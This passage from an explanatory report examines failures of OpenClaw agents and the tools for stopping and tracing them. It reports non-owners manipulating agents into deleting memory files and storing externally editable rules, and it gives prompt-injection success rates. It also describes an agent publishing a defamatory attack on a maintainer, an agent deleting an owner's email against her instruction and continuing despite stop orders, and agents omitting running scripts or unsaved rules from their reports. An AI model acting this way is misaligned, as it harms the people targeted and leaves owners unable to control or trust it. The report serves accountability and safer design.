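OpenClaw's maintainers reportedly reject the study's design. *The Premise*, a page on the unofficial website OpenClaw Report, attributes the objection to Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, and Vignesh, a core team member. They argue that OpenClaw is a personal assistant for a single user, but the researchers gave it elevated privileges and exposed it to the public on Discord. No first-hand statement from either seems to be available, so the wording may not be theirs. The Discord servers were private, however, although some of the people who instructed the agents were from outside the laboratory and the owners had never introduced them.

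Shapira and colleagues concede much of this in the revised paper. They write that their setup "does not implement the OpenClaw security recommendations". According to those recommendations, the agents are not meant for several users, and untrusted people should not have direct access to channels such as Discord. They describe the tested system as homebrewed, with multiple agents and users. The first version of the paper did not include this passage.

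The objection applies most strongly to the cases in which a non-owner used access that the recommendations would have denied. One researcher obtained a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. Another changed their Discord name to "Chris", opened a new private channel and persuaded Ash to delete its memory and instruction files. A third got Ash to store a link to a set of rules that he could keep editing from outside. Allowing only the owner to message the assistant closes these particular routes.

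Text from strangers can still reach a single-user assistant through email, web pages and skills. Shapira and colleagues argue that a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of input, so it cannot reliably tell them apart. *AutoRedClaw*, a set of security tests from October 2026, found that attacks on OpenClaw through instruction files, memory and skills succeeded more than 60% of the time on average. Average success rates were above 50% even for attacks on NemoClaw, one of the security-oriented alternatives tested. Because these were deliberate attacks, the figures are weak evidence of how often an assistant misbehaves in normal use, but they show that limiting the chat to one person leaves a serious problem unsolved.

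The objection applies less to the finding about background scripts, because the request was harmless and nothing in it depended on who made it. If Chris had asked Ash to keep a file up to date and watch it, Ash would probably have written the same two scripts, although the researchers did not test this. The unrestricted shell is a more important limitation. With tighter settings, the agent might have had to ask before starting a script, and the owner would then at least have known about it.

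The objection doesn't apply to the repeated email replies, because the people running the agents gave that instruction themselves. The gap between reports and reality doesn't depend on having several users either. Resetting a local email program leaves the provider's copy in place no matter who asks for the reset. The conversation in Case Study 16 needed two agents in one channel, but a single agent could just as easily promise its owner a new rule and fail to save it. The objection also has some bearing on who is at fault, a question that Shapira and colleagues raise but don't settle.

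Runaway activity can also occur in a personal installation. ClawdBytes' *I let Claude autonomously deploy OpenClaw and write an honest review* (2026) describes an agent that got stuck retrying a failed operation and sent 271 identical error messages to a Telegram channel. The user's commands to stop had no effect because the queue that handled them was locked, and the messages ended only when someone revoked the key that gave the agent access to its model. The incident cost $0.42. This is a second-hand summary of a review that Claude apparently wrote, so it is weak evidence. The fault was also different, because a software error started the loop and nobody had asked for ongoing work.

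### Whether newer models would do the same

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Case Study 4 with later models. *AutoRedClaw* tests newer systems, but it measures whether attacks succeed, not what an agent leaves running after an ordinary request. Later models may be better at asking when a task should end, but they may also be better at writing scripts that keep running, which would make an omission in the final report more serious.

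The experiment would be easy to repeat. An owner using the default settings could give an agent several monitoring requests, some with an end condition and some without. After each one, the experimenter would list the machine's processes and scheduled jobs and compare them with the agent's final message. Running each request many times on several models would give the failure rate, which the original study was not designed to measure. The experiment would also test whether the problem remains when only the owner gives instructions.

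## An instruction file edited by owner and agent: the MJ Rathbun case

In the laboratory study, Mira announced a new rule that the researchers could not find in its files. In the MJ Rathbun case of February 2026, an OpenClaw agent published an attack on a software developer. Its main instruction file turned out to contain two combative rules, but the agent's owner could not say when they were added.

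### From refused code to shutdown

MJ Rathbun offered code to open-source science projects through a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun. Around 10 February, it sent a pull request to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. A pull request is a proposed code change that maintainers can accept or close. This one replaced a slow array operation in three places, and by the agent's measurement, the new version took 36% less time.

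Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's maintainers, closed the request. It addressed a problem labeled "Good first issue", which marks easy work for newcomers (Willison, 2026). In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code. He had also spent more time describing the problem than fixing it would have taken, because he wanted a beginner to learn from it. The maintainers later judged the speed gain too fragile and too dependent on the machine, so they would not have accepted the change anyway.

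*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's blog dated 11 February, lists the agent's next steps under the heading "Counterattack". The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and found at least seven accepted changes that improved performance. It wrote a post accusing him of hypocrisy because the project had accepted his 25% speedup but refused the agent's 36% speedup. It published the post and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. The link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. It also planned to watch whether Shambaugh "doubles down" and to document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

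The attack was about 1,100 words long and, according to Shambaugh, included obviously invented facts. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog.

An apology soon followed on the same blog, and its web address includes the date 11 February. Longterm Wiki keeps a copy, which begins "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer". But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh publicly asked people running OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs.

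The owner came forward mid-month with an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. By then he had left the agent running for six days after the attack, and did not explain why. Shambaugh asked him to shut it down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The agent published a last post about its own configuration, and Sysdig's *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun* reports that it then stopped operating.

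### What the owner had set up

The owner had run the agent for "the last two weeks or so", according to the extracts in Feedbagel's *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*. He called it a social experiment. The agent's task was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, to keep it from leaking his personal data.

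The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator switched between models from several providers so no single company could see everything the agent did. As a result, no provider would hold a complete record of its activity. Neither The Decoder nor Shambaugh identifies the model that wrote the attack. This is a serious gap because tests by Wang and colleagues showed that models differ widely in how strictly they follow the same instruction file.

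The owner told the agent to create cron jobs for checking mentions on GitHub, finding projects, submitting code and answering comments. He told it to create such jobs "for almost everything" and to manage them itself, which left the agent to decide what each job did and how often it ran.

The owner also told the agent to build a website and blog often about its work, including its dealings with people on GitHub. Shambaugh quotes the owner's explanation that he could then read what the agent was doing without needing to receive messages. Because he oversaw the agent through its public blog, he could learn about a post only once everyone else could read it. He hadn't asked for the hostility in the post about the refused pull request, but he had told the agent to write publicly about exchanges of this kind.

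His direct messages were short, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent told him about a comment on its work, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

The last layer was `SOUL.md`, which opened with "You're important" and "Your a scientific programming God!" Further down, it instructed the agent to have strong opinions, call things out and push back when necessary. "The Only Real Rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was fair game. The file contained one instruction against an insulting post and several that could encourage one, and the model had to weigh them. Shambaugh remarks on how ordinary the text is. It contains none of the tricks people use to get a model past its safety training.

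The file ended with an invitation for the agent to change it: "This file is yours to evolve." It also had a request, just before that sentence, for the agent to tell the user about any change. The invitation appears word for word in OpenClaw's default `SOUL.md`, so it came from the framework's developers and the owner left it in.

### Whether the owner ordered the attack

Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives rough odds for each, based on his own judgment. He thinks it makes little difference to anyone targeted by such a post which explanation is correct.

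Shambaugh puts the probability at 75% that the agent acted autonomously, writing the attack without the owner ordering, reviewing or approving it. GitHub's records show the account active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The original pull request and the apology both fall within that period, and the attack appeared eight hours into it. The agent researched Shambaugh and produced posts of around 1,000 words in succession, faster than a person could have done by hand. The posts read like a model's prose, whereas the owner's statement rambles and has spelling errors. Shambaugh adds that there was little reason to expect the story to spread, and that a troll would probably have attacked more people and not apologized.

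**The second explanation, rated 20% likely, is that the owner directed the attack**, or saw it coming and approved it. He is anonymous, nobody can verify his account, and he waited six days to give it. His apology was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." He might have wanted attention while excitement about OpenClaw was high. A financial motive is also possible, because someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News, but Shambaugh thinks it was more likely opportunists unconnected to the agent.

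Shambaugh assigns the remaining 5% to a human posing as an AI, who either wrote the attack or manually prompted a chatbot to write it. His reasons are that no agent was known to have done anything similar before, and that a Tsinghua University study attributed an estimated 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to humans pretending to be agents. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is similarly cautious and calls Rathbun an "alleged AI agent". The AI Incident Database's *matplotlib* page says the agent "allegedly" published the post.

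Most of the technical evidence counts against the last explanation and does little to distinguish between the other two. The 59 hours of activity and the style of the posts suggest that software did the work. But the public record on GitHub would look the same if the owner had sent the agent one short message at the right moment. Before the owner came forward, Shambaugh wrote that the activity record did not establish whether someone had directed the attack.

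The messages between the owner and the agent would answer the question, but only GitHub activity is public. The remaining evidence is the arguments about motive, some comments by the agent and the owner's denial. In one comment, the agent stated that the owner's guidance about dealing with maintainers came after the matplotlib incident. The agent also claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against relying on such a confused comment. The owner's denial, as Shambaugh quotes it, includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". That sentence comes between two denials, so the owner probably left out a "not". The Decoder reports the statement as a denial.

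### What rests on the owner's word

The statement appeared on the agent's blog, so its author evidently had access to the blog and was probably the owner. But only his word supports the claims that he rotated between models, that he sent only short messages, and that he did not read the attack before the agent published it. He also says that when the agent reported the negative reaction, he told it only "you should act more professional".

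The text of `SOUL.md` has slightly more support, because the agent's last post reproduced the same file except for the last several lines. But the owner controlled the agent, so the second copy is hardly independent. Both copies also date from the end of the affair. The agent could edit the file throughout the six days, and the owner had by then asked it to behave better, so the version in use on the night of the attack may have been different.

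### Who wrote the two combative lines

The owner said he did not know when two of the file's rules, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", had been added or changed. The first continues with an instruction not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The owner mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, where it could have picked up ideas from other agents' posts.

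Shambaugh divides the autonomous explanation into two versions, according to who wrote the file. In the first, the owner wrote it much as it stands, and the attack was a predictable result of his carelessness, even if he didn't intend it. As evidence for this version, Shambaugh cites the spelling mistakes, the owner's interest in playing down his part, and the instruction that the agent should report changes. In the second, the agent arrived at the text gradually through its own edits. The evidence he cites for this is the default invitation to edit, the many lines that read like a model's writing, and the minimal supervision. Shambaugh suspects that the owner wrote some lines and the agent wrote others.

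Someone strengthened the wording of OpenClaw's default file. The instruction to "have opinions" became "Have strong opinions", and "You're becoming someone" became "You're important". Comparing the two versions doesn't show whether the owner or the agent made these edits.

Spelling and punctuation give further clues about who wrote the two disputed rules. The rule on free speech tells the agent to support the "USA 1st ammendment". Language models seldom misspell such a common word, so a person probably typed it at some point. In the copy that Shambaugh published, "Don't stand down" is the only rule with curly apostrophes, while the rest of the file has straight ones. Shambaugh noticed curly apostrophes in the owner's statement and straight ones in the agent's posts, and took the difference as a sign that the owner had written the statement in a word processor.

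Both clues suggest a human author, but that person may not have been the owner and may not have edited the file directly. The agent could have copied a sentence from one of the owner's messages or from a post on Moltbook. The owner may also have typed both rules and forgotten, since someone who changes a file casually may not remember each edit, even after only two weeks.

The instruction to report changes doesn't settle the matter either. The owner should have heard about any new rule if the agent followed that instruction, but it was only text, so the agent may not have. Any notice would also have gone to an owner who had said he preferred not to get messages.

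### A user who found conclusions about himself

Self-editing like this is a normal part of OpenClaw, and users often welcome the results. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), a machine-learning researcher describes running OpenClaw on a small Nvidia computer. He counted seven instruction and memory files that the system updated on its own, and he opened `USER.md` to see what it had written about him.

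The file contained a "Strategic decision filter" describing how the owner makes choices. He found it accurate but was certain he had never told the agent this, so he concluded that it had worked it out from watching him. Another passage described what makes an assistant valuable. He thought it belonged in `SOUL.md` and asked the agent about it. `SOUL.md` was mostly the default text, with a short section of things the agent had learned. The agent told him it didn't yet have enough experience to rewrite the fundamental parts.

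This one installation is only weak evidence about how fast such files drift, but it shows that an agent can edit freely for a while and leave most of `SOUL.md` unchanged. That makes it a little less likely that the agent's edits alone made Rathbun's file combative. However, this researcher often talked to his agent and corrected it, and he hadn't connected it to a public platform where people argued with it.

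One of the owner's corrections shows how hard it can be to name a single author for a rule. When he noticed the agent going in circles on a faulty script, he told it so and said it should take notes on what it had tried. The agent then saved a lasting rule for itself about being structured and taking notes while debugging. The agent wrote the rule, but the idea came from the owner, who had been talking about one script. "Don't stand down" could also have begun as an offhand remark by the owner that the agent turned into a general rule.

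The researcher recognized the passages that weren't his because he remembered what he had said. That method becomes less reliable as the files grow, and it works only for claims an owner can check against memory. A wrong conclusion in `USER.md` would look just like a right one. If the agent had decided that he disliked being consulted, it might have stopped asking him, and he would have had no occasion to correct it.

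### Whether unclear authorship excuses the owner

The case for excusing the owner is that he asked for bug fixes and may never have seen the rules that led to the attack. The framework's developers invited the agent to edit its own instructions, and the model's provider trained the model. On this view, he is like someone whose employee adopted a bad policy without telling him. Rathbun itself made a version of this argument in a comment, claiming that an operator can do little to correct an agent "beyond adding a system prompt note".

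That claim is wrong. The owner could have withdrawn the agent's access to GitHub, deleted its cron jobs, made `SOUL.md` read-only or switched off the virtual machine. A model wrote the comment, so it doesn't prove what the owner thought, but other people might find the reasoning attractive.

The broader argument also fails, because the owner made the choices that left the authorship unclear. He let the agent edit its rules and kept no history he could produce afterwards. He delegated the schedules, told the agent not to ask him about replies, and arranged to read its posts only after publication. Sysdig sums up his statement as "it wasn't me, I just unleashed the agent without supervision". He had evidently considered that the agent might do damage, since he isolated it from his own data, but he took no comparable precaution for the people it would deal with.

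The attack does not depend on the two disputed rules either. Without them, the file would still have described the agent as a programming god who should have strong opinions and call things out. The owner called only those two rules a mystery, so he presumably recognized at least some of the others.

The six days are a separate matter from who wrote "Don't stand down". Once the agent had told the owner about the reaction, he knew that it had published something people objected to, and he let it continue while the attack was still online. Apart from GitHub or the model providers, who might have intervened, only he could have switched the agent off.

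The owner's fault depends on whether he ordered the attack and who wrote the rules. If he ordered it, he deliberately used the agent to harm someone. If he wrote the rules but didn't order the attack, he was careless about how a model would apply them. If the agent wrote the rules, he failed to check them, and the developers who made self-editing the default share more of the blame. He is responsible in every case, although his legal liability to Shambaugh would depend on the applicable law.

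### What a version history would have settled

Before the owner came forward, Shambaugh wrote that "we need to see the history" of the `SOUL.md` file, but he received only a single version. A full history could have settled some of the open questions, particularly if the owner and the agent had saved their changes under separate accounts.

| Question | Would a version history with authors answer it? |
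|---|---|
| When did each rule enter `SOUL.md`? | Yes, to within the interval between saved versions |
| Did the owner or the agent make the edit? | Yes, provided neither could use the other's account |
| What did the file contain during the attack? | Yes |
| What prompted the edit? | Only if the entry also recorded the message or post behind it |
| Did the agent tell the owner about the change? | No, that would take their messages |
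| Did the owner order or approve the attack? | No, that would also take their messages |
| Did the two rules cause the attack? | No, that would take repeated tests with and without them |
| How much of the blame is the owner's? | No, though it would show how carefully he had supervised the file |

The first three answers would have resolved most of the dispute over self-editing. If the history had shown the agent adding "Don't stand down" after a session on Moltbook, it would have directly supported Shambaugh's idea of gradual drift. If it had shown the owner adding the rule on the first day, the owner's uncertainty would have looked like poor memory or an excuse. If the rule had appeared only after the attack, it could not have helped cause it.

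To find out whether the two lines caused the attack, someone would have to give an agent the same refused pull request many times, with and without those lines. The tester would also need to know which model was running during the attack, or else repeat the test on every model the owner had used. Even then, the test could only show whether the lines changed how often the agent turned hostile, and could not prove why it did so on that one occasion.

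The history would also need protection from the people and programs it describes. Git, the usual tool for this, accepts any author name it is given, and someone with full control of a repository can rewrite its past. An anonymous owner could therefore have produced a convincing but false history. A copy sent automatically to a service where neither he nor the agent could alter it would have been much better evidence.

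An automatic notice of each edit to `SOUL.md`, like the one that would have helped with Mira's unrecorded rule, might be enough for an ordinary owner. The owner could accept or reverse the edit while still remembering what they had said to the agent that day. Rathbun's owner might have ignored such notices too, but he could not then have said he didn't know when the rules appeared.

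## Stopping a running agent: the Summer Yue inbox incident

Summer Yue is a director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to keep AI systems doing what people intend. On 23 February 2026, she posted on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email although she had told it to ask first. Unlike Rathbun's owner, who could have switched off his agent on any of six days and didn't, Yue wanted hers to stop immediately, but three orders from her phone had no effect.

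### What she asked for and what the agent did

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she gave it one more inbox. She asked it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on what she called her toy inbox.

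Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post with a description of the screenshots. The agent ran a command to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of messages to keep, which it labeled a "nuclear option". At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The commands continued, and one carried the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes on it.

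Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that the agent later told Yue it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Some accounts exaggerate the damage. The "nuclear option" spared recent mail and anything on the keep list, but *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that the agent "deleted her entire inbox". Gmail, the service involved, normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue could probably have restored them.

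Most of what is known about the incident comes from Yue. Ahmed and Krebs on Security (2026) both retell her posts, so the wide coverage adds little independent evidence. Her screenshots and her readiness to blame herself make it unlikely that she invented the incident, though PC Gamer wondered whether it was real because she never tried the single word "stop".

### How a long conversation can lose an instruction

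Yue's explanation was that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. Compaction is the replacement of older parts of a conversation with a summary so that the rest fits the model's limit. OpenClaw's *Compaction* and Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* together give the steps:

1. The conversation fills the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Everything in the prompt counts toward it, including the result of every tool call.
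2. As the conversation nears the limit, OpenClaw reminds the agent to save important notes to its memory files.
3. A model condenses the older turns into a summary, which OpenClaw saves in the session transcript.
4. OpenClaw puts the summary before the model in place of those turns and leaves recent messages intact.
5. The agent carries on. The full conversation stays on disk, but the model no longer sees the older part.

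Suppose a model has a context window of 200,000 tokens, the standing text takes up 20,000, and each email adds 500. A toy inbox of 40 emails brings the total to 40,000, so OpenClaw compacts nothing. An inbox of 400 emails would bring it to 220,000, so OpenClaw has to compact before the agent has read them all. The owner's request came before the emails, so it is in the part that OpenClaw summarizes. If the summary records that she wanted old mail cleared out but omits that she wanted to approve it first, the model continues clearing out mail without waiting for her approval.

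A test on a small inbox can't reveal this failure, even over many weeks, if the conversation never gets long enough to need a summary. An owner can test for it more directly by triggering compaction with `/compact`, which OpenClaw's *Slash commands* lists among the session controls. She could give the agent her rule in a test inbox, send `/compact`, and see whether it still asks before deleting. She would need to repeat this several times because the summary can differ each time.

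Yue's explanation is plausible. An earlier edition of the same documentation, OpenClaw's *Compaction* (2026), shows that OpenClaw already compacted long conversations before the incident. But there are two reasons to treat the cause as unconfirmed. First, when Yue later asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This seems to contradict the claim that the instruction was lost, but her question had repeated the instruction, so the model could have agreed without having retained it. Second, Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had deleted the lines she could find telling the agent to be proactive from its instruction files, but thought she might have missed something. A leftover line could have encouraged the agent to act even if her instruction had survived.

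The saved summary would help decide between these explanations, because it would show whether compaction lost her condition or the model had it and acted anyway. Yue does not appear to have published the summary.

### Why a rule in chat is weaker than one in software

A rule given in chat works only if it survives every summary and the model then follows it. Putting the rule in a file helps it survive, because compaction doesn't alter files. It doesn't ensure that the model follows the rule, since the written principles that Wang and colleagues tested only halved the harmful actions.

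After the incident, the agent wrote what it called a "hard rule" into `MEMORY.md`. The rule required it to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting, and barred it from carrying out bulk operations on email, messages, calendars or anything else external on its own. This was much broader than Yue's instruction, which had concerned one inbox. She apparently hadn't asked for the rule, though she probably welcomed it. But it was only a written instruction, with nothing to enforce it, and a scheduled job running in its own session might not even receive it.

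If the agent had been limited to read-only access to the mailbox, its deletion commands would have failed, whatever was still in the model's context. Read-only access would have been enough, since Yue had asked only for suggestions. The drawback is that after approving the suggestions, the owner must either delete the mail herself or temporarily grant wider access. Alternatively, the gateway could enforce an approval step.

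### The words that stopped a run

OpenClaw already had a stop command that didn't depend on the model, but Yue's messages did not trigger it. At the time, the framework checked whether the whole message, ignoring capitals, was one of six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows the code before and after it expanded this list. The separate command `/stop` also worked. "STOP OPENCLAW" did not match, so the framework handled it as ordinary conversation.

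It isn't clear whether the model ever received Yue's orders, because OpenClaw could hold messages in a queue while the agent was busy. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, the default in September 2026 was to pass a new message to the model at the next opportunity during the run, but an owner could choose to have messages wait until the run ended. If her orders were still in the queue, the common claim that the agent ignored her is wrong, because the model had not yet received them.

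The developers changed the stop words within two days. Their first revision added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", which match two of Yue's messages, but its tests specified that "do not do that" should still not stop a run. The notes for version 2026.2.24, which OpenClaw dates to 25 February, include that phrase and stop words in other languages (OpenClaw, 2026), so all three of her orders would now cancel a run.

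By September the documented list had gained "halt" and no longer included "wait", so an owner who learned the original six words can no longer count on "wait". The message must still match a listed phrase exactly, so "Please stop deleting my email" would go to the model as conversation. The rule is strict because people also use "stop" in ordinary requests, and a looser rule would sometimes cancel work they wanted.

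### Five ways to stop, and what continues

Owners may say they have "stopped the assistant" after doing any of five things, and all of them can leave something running.

| Action | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an ordinary chat message | Whatever the model agrees to end | Everything |
| Cancelling the current run | The run, queued follow-ups in the same session, and sub-agents the run started | Background processes, other sessions, all schedules, rules in outside services |
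| Pausing the gateway's schedules | Future heartbeats and cron runs | A run already in progress, replies to messages, operating-system schedules, rules in outside services |
| Stopping the gateway | Chat access and the gateway's schedules | Operating-system schedules, independent scripts, rules in outside services |
| Withdrawing account access | The agent's use of that account | The agent itself, all schedules, other accounts, rules already saved in the service |

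An ordinary message is useful for correcting an agent that is working normally, but it is a poor emergency stop. Even a model that would comply can't do so until the framework delivers the message.

To cancel a run, the owner sends `/stop` or one of the listed phrases, or clicks Stop in the Control UI. According to All Things How, the gateway drops commands from anyone not on its list of allowed senders. Background processes are a more serious gap, because OpenClaw's documentation tells the owner to ask the agent to run a separate command to kill them, which makes the stop depend on the model again. If Yue's agent had put its deletion loop in the background, sending "stop" might have ended the run while the loop kept deleting mail.

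To pause schedules, the owner disables the cron jobs and the heartbeat, or switches off the gateway's scheduler. This prevents the next run but does not cancel the current one. If the owner disables only individual jobs, the agent may create another the next time someone asks it to monitor something.

The command `openclaw gateway stop` shuts down the whole gateway, and All Things How warns that people confuse it with `/stop`. Even then, a second copy of the gateway may be running. Browser control can also stay available without a running gateway, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.2* (2026). Restarting is also risky because, from version 2026.9.2, some interrupted tasks resume after a restart, according to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026), in addition to any scheduled jobs the gateway missed. An owner who stops the gateway in the middle of a deletion should therefore check what will resume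 before restarting it.

Yue killed every process, which stopped any scripts the agent had left running as well as the gateway. This would not have removed a job scheduled in the operating system, which could have started a new script an hour later.

The owner can withdraw the agent's access to an account in the outside service's settings, usually from any device. Yue might have been able to do this from her phone, and it would have worked even against a script that no longer needed the model. Revoking the key to the language model, which ended the flood of error messages in the ClawdBytes account, would have been less effective here, because a deletion loop the agent had already started could continue even if the agent could make no new decisions.

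Withdrawing access also leaves in place any rules the agent saved in the service. If the agent had created a filter that deleted every newsletter, Yue would have to remove the filter in the mail account.

When an agent is damaging one account, an owner who can reach that account's settings should usually revoke the agent's access first, because this works even if she doesn't know which schedule or process is responsible. She can then cancel the run, pause the schedules and look for anything left on the machine or in the service.

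### The user's mistake and the design of the stop command

Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success on her toy inbox had made her overconfident. Many commenters agreed, some harshly because of her job. They had a point, because she gave the agent the power to delete mail for a task that only required reading it, and she relied on a chat instruction to prevent deletion. Her real inbox was also larger than the toy one, which by her account caused the failure.

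The AI researcher Gary Marcus objects more broadly to using OpenClaw. According to Verkkouutiset's Finnish news report *Metan johtaja liitti tekoälyagentin sähköpostiinsa*, he compared it to giving a stranger from a bar full control of your computer, including your passwords. By that reasoning, installing OpenClaw would be the mistake, whatever the size of the inbox. The comparison is too sweeping for an agent that can only read one mailbox, but it fits an installation with broad access and few limits.

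Blaming Yue for the failed stop is less convincing. PC Gamer quotes a reply on X that the agent would have aborted if she had "just said 'stop'". The reply is right about the code, but two of her messages began with "stop". An emergency command has to work for a frightened person who hasn't memorized a list of commands. The developers seem to have accepted at least part of this argument, because they changed the software to recognize what she had typed. Verkkouutiset reports that Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, described adding safeguards as his most important task.

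A longer list of stop phrases will still miss some. A stop button is more reliable because the software doesn't have to interpret it, and the Control UI already had one in February. But Yue was using a messaging app, so she needed an equally obvious control there, or a way to reach the Control UI from her phone.

Yue's mistake made the deletion possible, and the narrow list of stop words helped it continue for at least two minutes after her first order. She bears some responsibility for the lost mail, but the developers are still responsible for the narrow list, because people most need a stop command when they have already made a mistake.

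At the Mobile World Congress in March, Crawford used the incident to ask how people could delegate to agents safely. She criticized "accountability laundering", in which a company blames its algorithm for a harm and nobody takes responsibility. That criticism doesn't fit this case well, since Yue blamed herself and the developers changed their code, but Crawford's demand for an end-to-end audit does apply. A record of the summary and the message queue would show whether Yue's instruction disappeared during compaction and whether the model received any of her orders before she reached the Mac mini.

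## Tracing which rule acted: Home Assistant

In both Rathbun's case and Yue's, it remained unclear which instruction had led the agent to act. Home Assistant, open-source software that runs a smart home from the owner's machine, keeps a record that can show this for many of its actions. Its users had several rules acting on the same lamp or heater long before language models could control a home. Since 2024, owners have also been able to let a language model operate their devices, as Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* (2024) describes.

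Most rules in Home Assistant are automations. An automation has a trigger that starts it, optional conditions that Home Assistant checks at that moment, and one or more actions. Researchers call this form a trigger-action rule, or "if this, then that".

### One lamp with three causes

Suppose a hall lamp has two automations. The motion rule turns it on when a sensor detects movement, and the schedule turns it off at 23:00. People in the house can also control the lamp through Assist, Home Assistant's voice assistant, which the owner has connected to a language model. One evening the motion rule turns the lamp on at 22:40 and the schedule turns it off at 23:00. At 23:10 the owner's partner asks Assist for light and then goes to bed. The owner finds the lamp on in the morning and suspects the motion rule.

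She can check because Home Assistant attaches a context, a small set of identifiers, to each change. Home Assistant's *State and state object* lists three fields. The `id` identifies the context, the `user_id` identifies the account that started the change, and the `parent_id` points to the context that caused this one. Either of the last two may be empty. The lamp's record would look roughly like this, with letters in place of the long identifiers:

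| Time | Change | `id` | `parent_id` | `user_id` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:40 | The sensor detects motion | A | None | None |
| 22:40 | The motion rule turns the lamp on | B | A | None |
| 23:00 | The schedule turns the lamp off | C | Probably none | None |
| 23:10 | The assistant turns the lamp on | D | None | The partner's account, if the request carries it |

To trace the change at 22:40, the owner starts from the lamp's entry, which has context B. The motion rule's run has the same context, whose parent, A, belongs to the sensor. The entry for the light she found on in the morning has context D. No automation's run has that context, so neither rule turned the lamp on that time.

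If she had compared only the `id` fields, she would have found the motion rule but not the sensor. An automation always gets a new context, even when its trigger already has one. According to the documentation for Home Assistant's database, this is meant to keep the automation's actions separate from the permissions of whoever triggered it. So if the partner had started an automation by pressing a button in the app, the lamp's context would have no user, and the partner's account would appear in the parent context.

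The schedule's context probably has no parent because some triggers don't create a context. The chain then ends at the automation. That is enough here because the owner can open the automation and see that it runs at 23:00.

Until recently, users had to guess which automation was responsible for a change, open it and work backward to whatever had triggered it, according to *2026.9*, Home Assistant's September release notes (Frenck, 2026). They can now select a change in Activity, the software's list of recent events, and see the whole chain from the original cause to the device. Automations still have no built-in way to follow a chain to its origin. If the owner wanted the schedule to spare a lamp that a person had turned on, the rule could read the lamp's latest context, but it might miss a person earlier in the chain.

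### What a trace keeps and loses

A context identifies the automation that acted. To see why it acted, the owner opens its trace, a step-by-step record of one run. According to Home Assistant's *Testing automations*, a trace shows the trigger, the result of each condition, what each action did and which variables changed. It also keeps the automation's configuration from that run, so if the owner rewrites the motion rule on Tuesday, Monday's trace still contains the old version. Rathbun's owner had no such copy of `SOUL.md` from the night of the attack.

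Traces disappear quickly, however. By default, Home Assistant keeps the last five for each automation, including those from runs that stop immediately. Suppose the owner adds a condition that the motion rule may act only between 06:00 and 23:00. If a cat passes the sensor five times during the night, five runs stop at the condition and their traces replace the one from 22:40. Activity would still show the change, but the trace explaining it would be gone. She can raise the limit by editing the automation's text. A power cut also erases any traces made since the last restart, and an automation written by hand has no traces unless its author gave it an `id`.

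The context shows who or what set off an action, and the trace shows what the rule contained, but neither identifies who wrote the rule. Both would look the same whether the owner or an agent had created the motion rule, so records like these would not have settled who wrote Rathbun's two disputed rules.

### Changes without a recorded cause

Home Assistant may show a change with the note "No cause was recorded for this activity". Home Assistant's *Troubleshooting automations* explains that such a change often came from outside Home Assistant, for example from a button on the device, the manufacturer's app or a schedule stored on the device itself. If the owner had set the 23:00 switch-off in the lamp maker's app, she would see the lamp go off for no apparent reason and would have to remember that the app had schedules too.

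Owners can also accidentally remove the record of what caused a change. In the forum thread *Activity logs becoming more and more useless?*, a user had stopped recording automations to make the database smaller, expecting to lose only the record of changes to the automations themselves. A couple of months later, Activity no longer showed which automation was behind a radiator valve's changes, and the user at first thought this was a bug.

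Add-ons sometimes leave out the necessary fields. In *Using context*, another user found that a button press on the dashboard carried the user's name, but a press by a scheduler extension had no `parent_id`, so Activity couldn't show where it came from. These are single reports, so they don't establish how common such gaps are.

An empty `user_id` can mean that either an automation or a person acted. *Setting a boolean based on context.user_id* describes a user's attempt to detect when a person, rather than an automation, had turned on an attic fan. The user assumed that only automations left the field empty, but it was also empty when someone used an Amazon Echo speaker. A rule based on that assumption would classify a spoken request as an automation.

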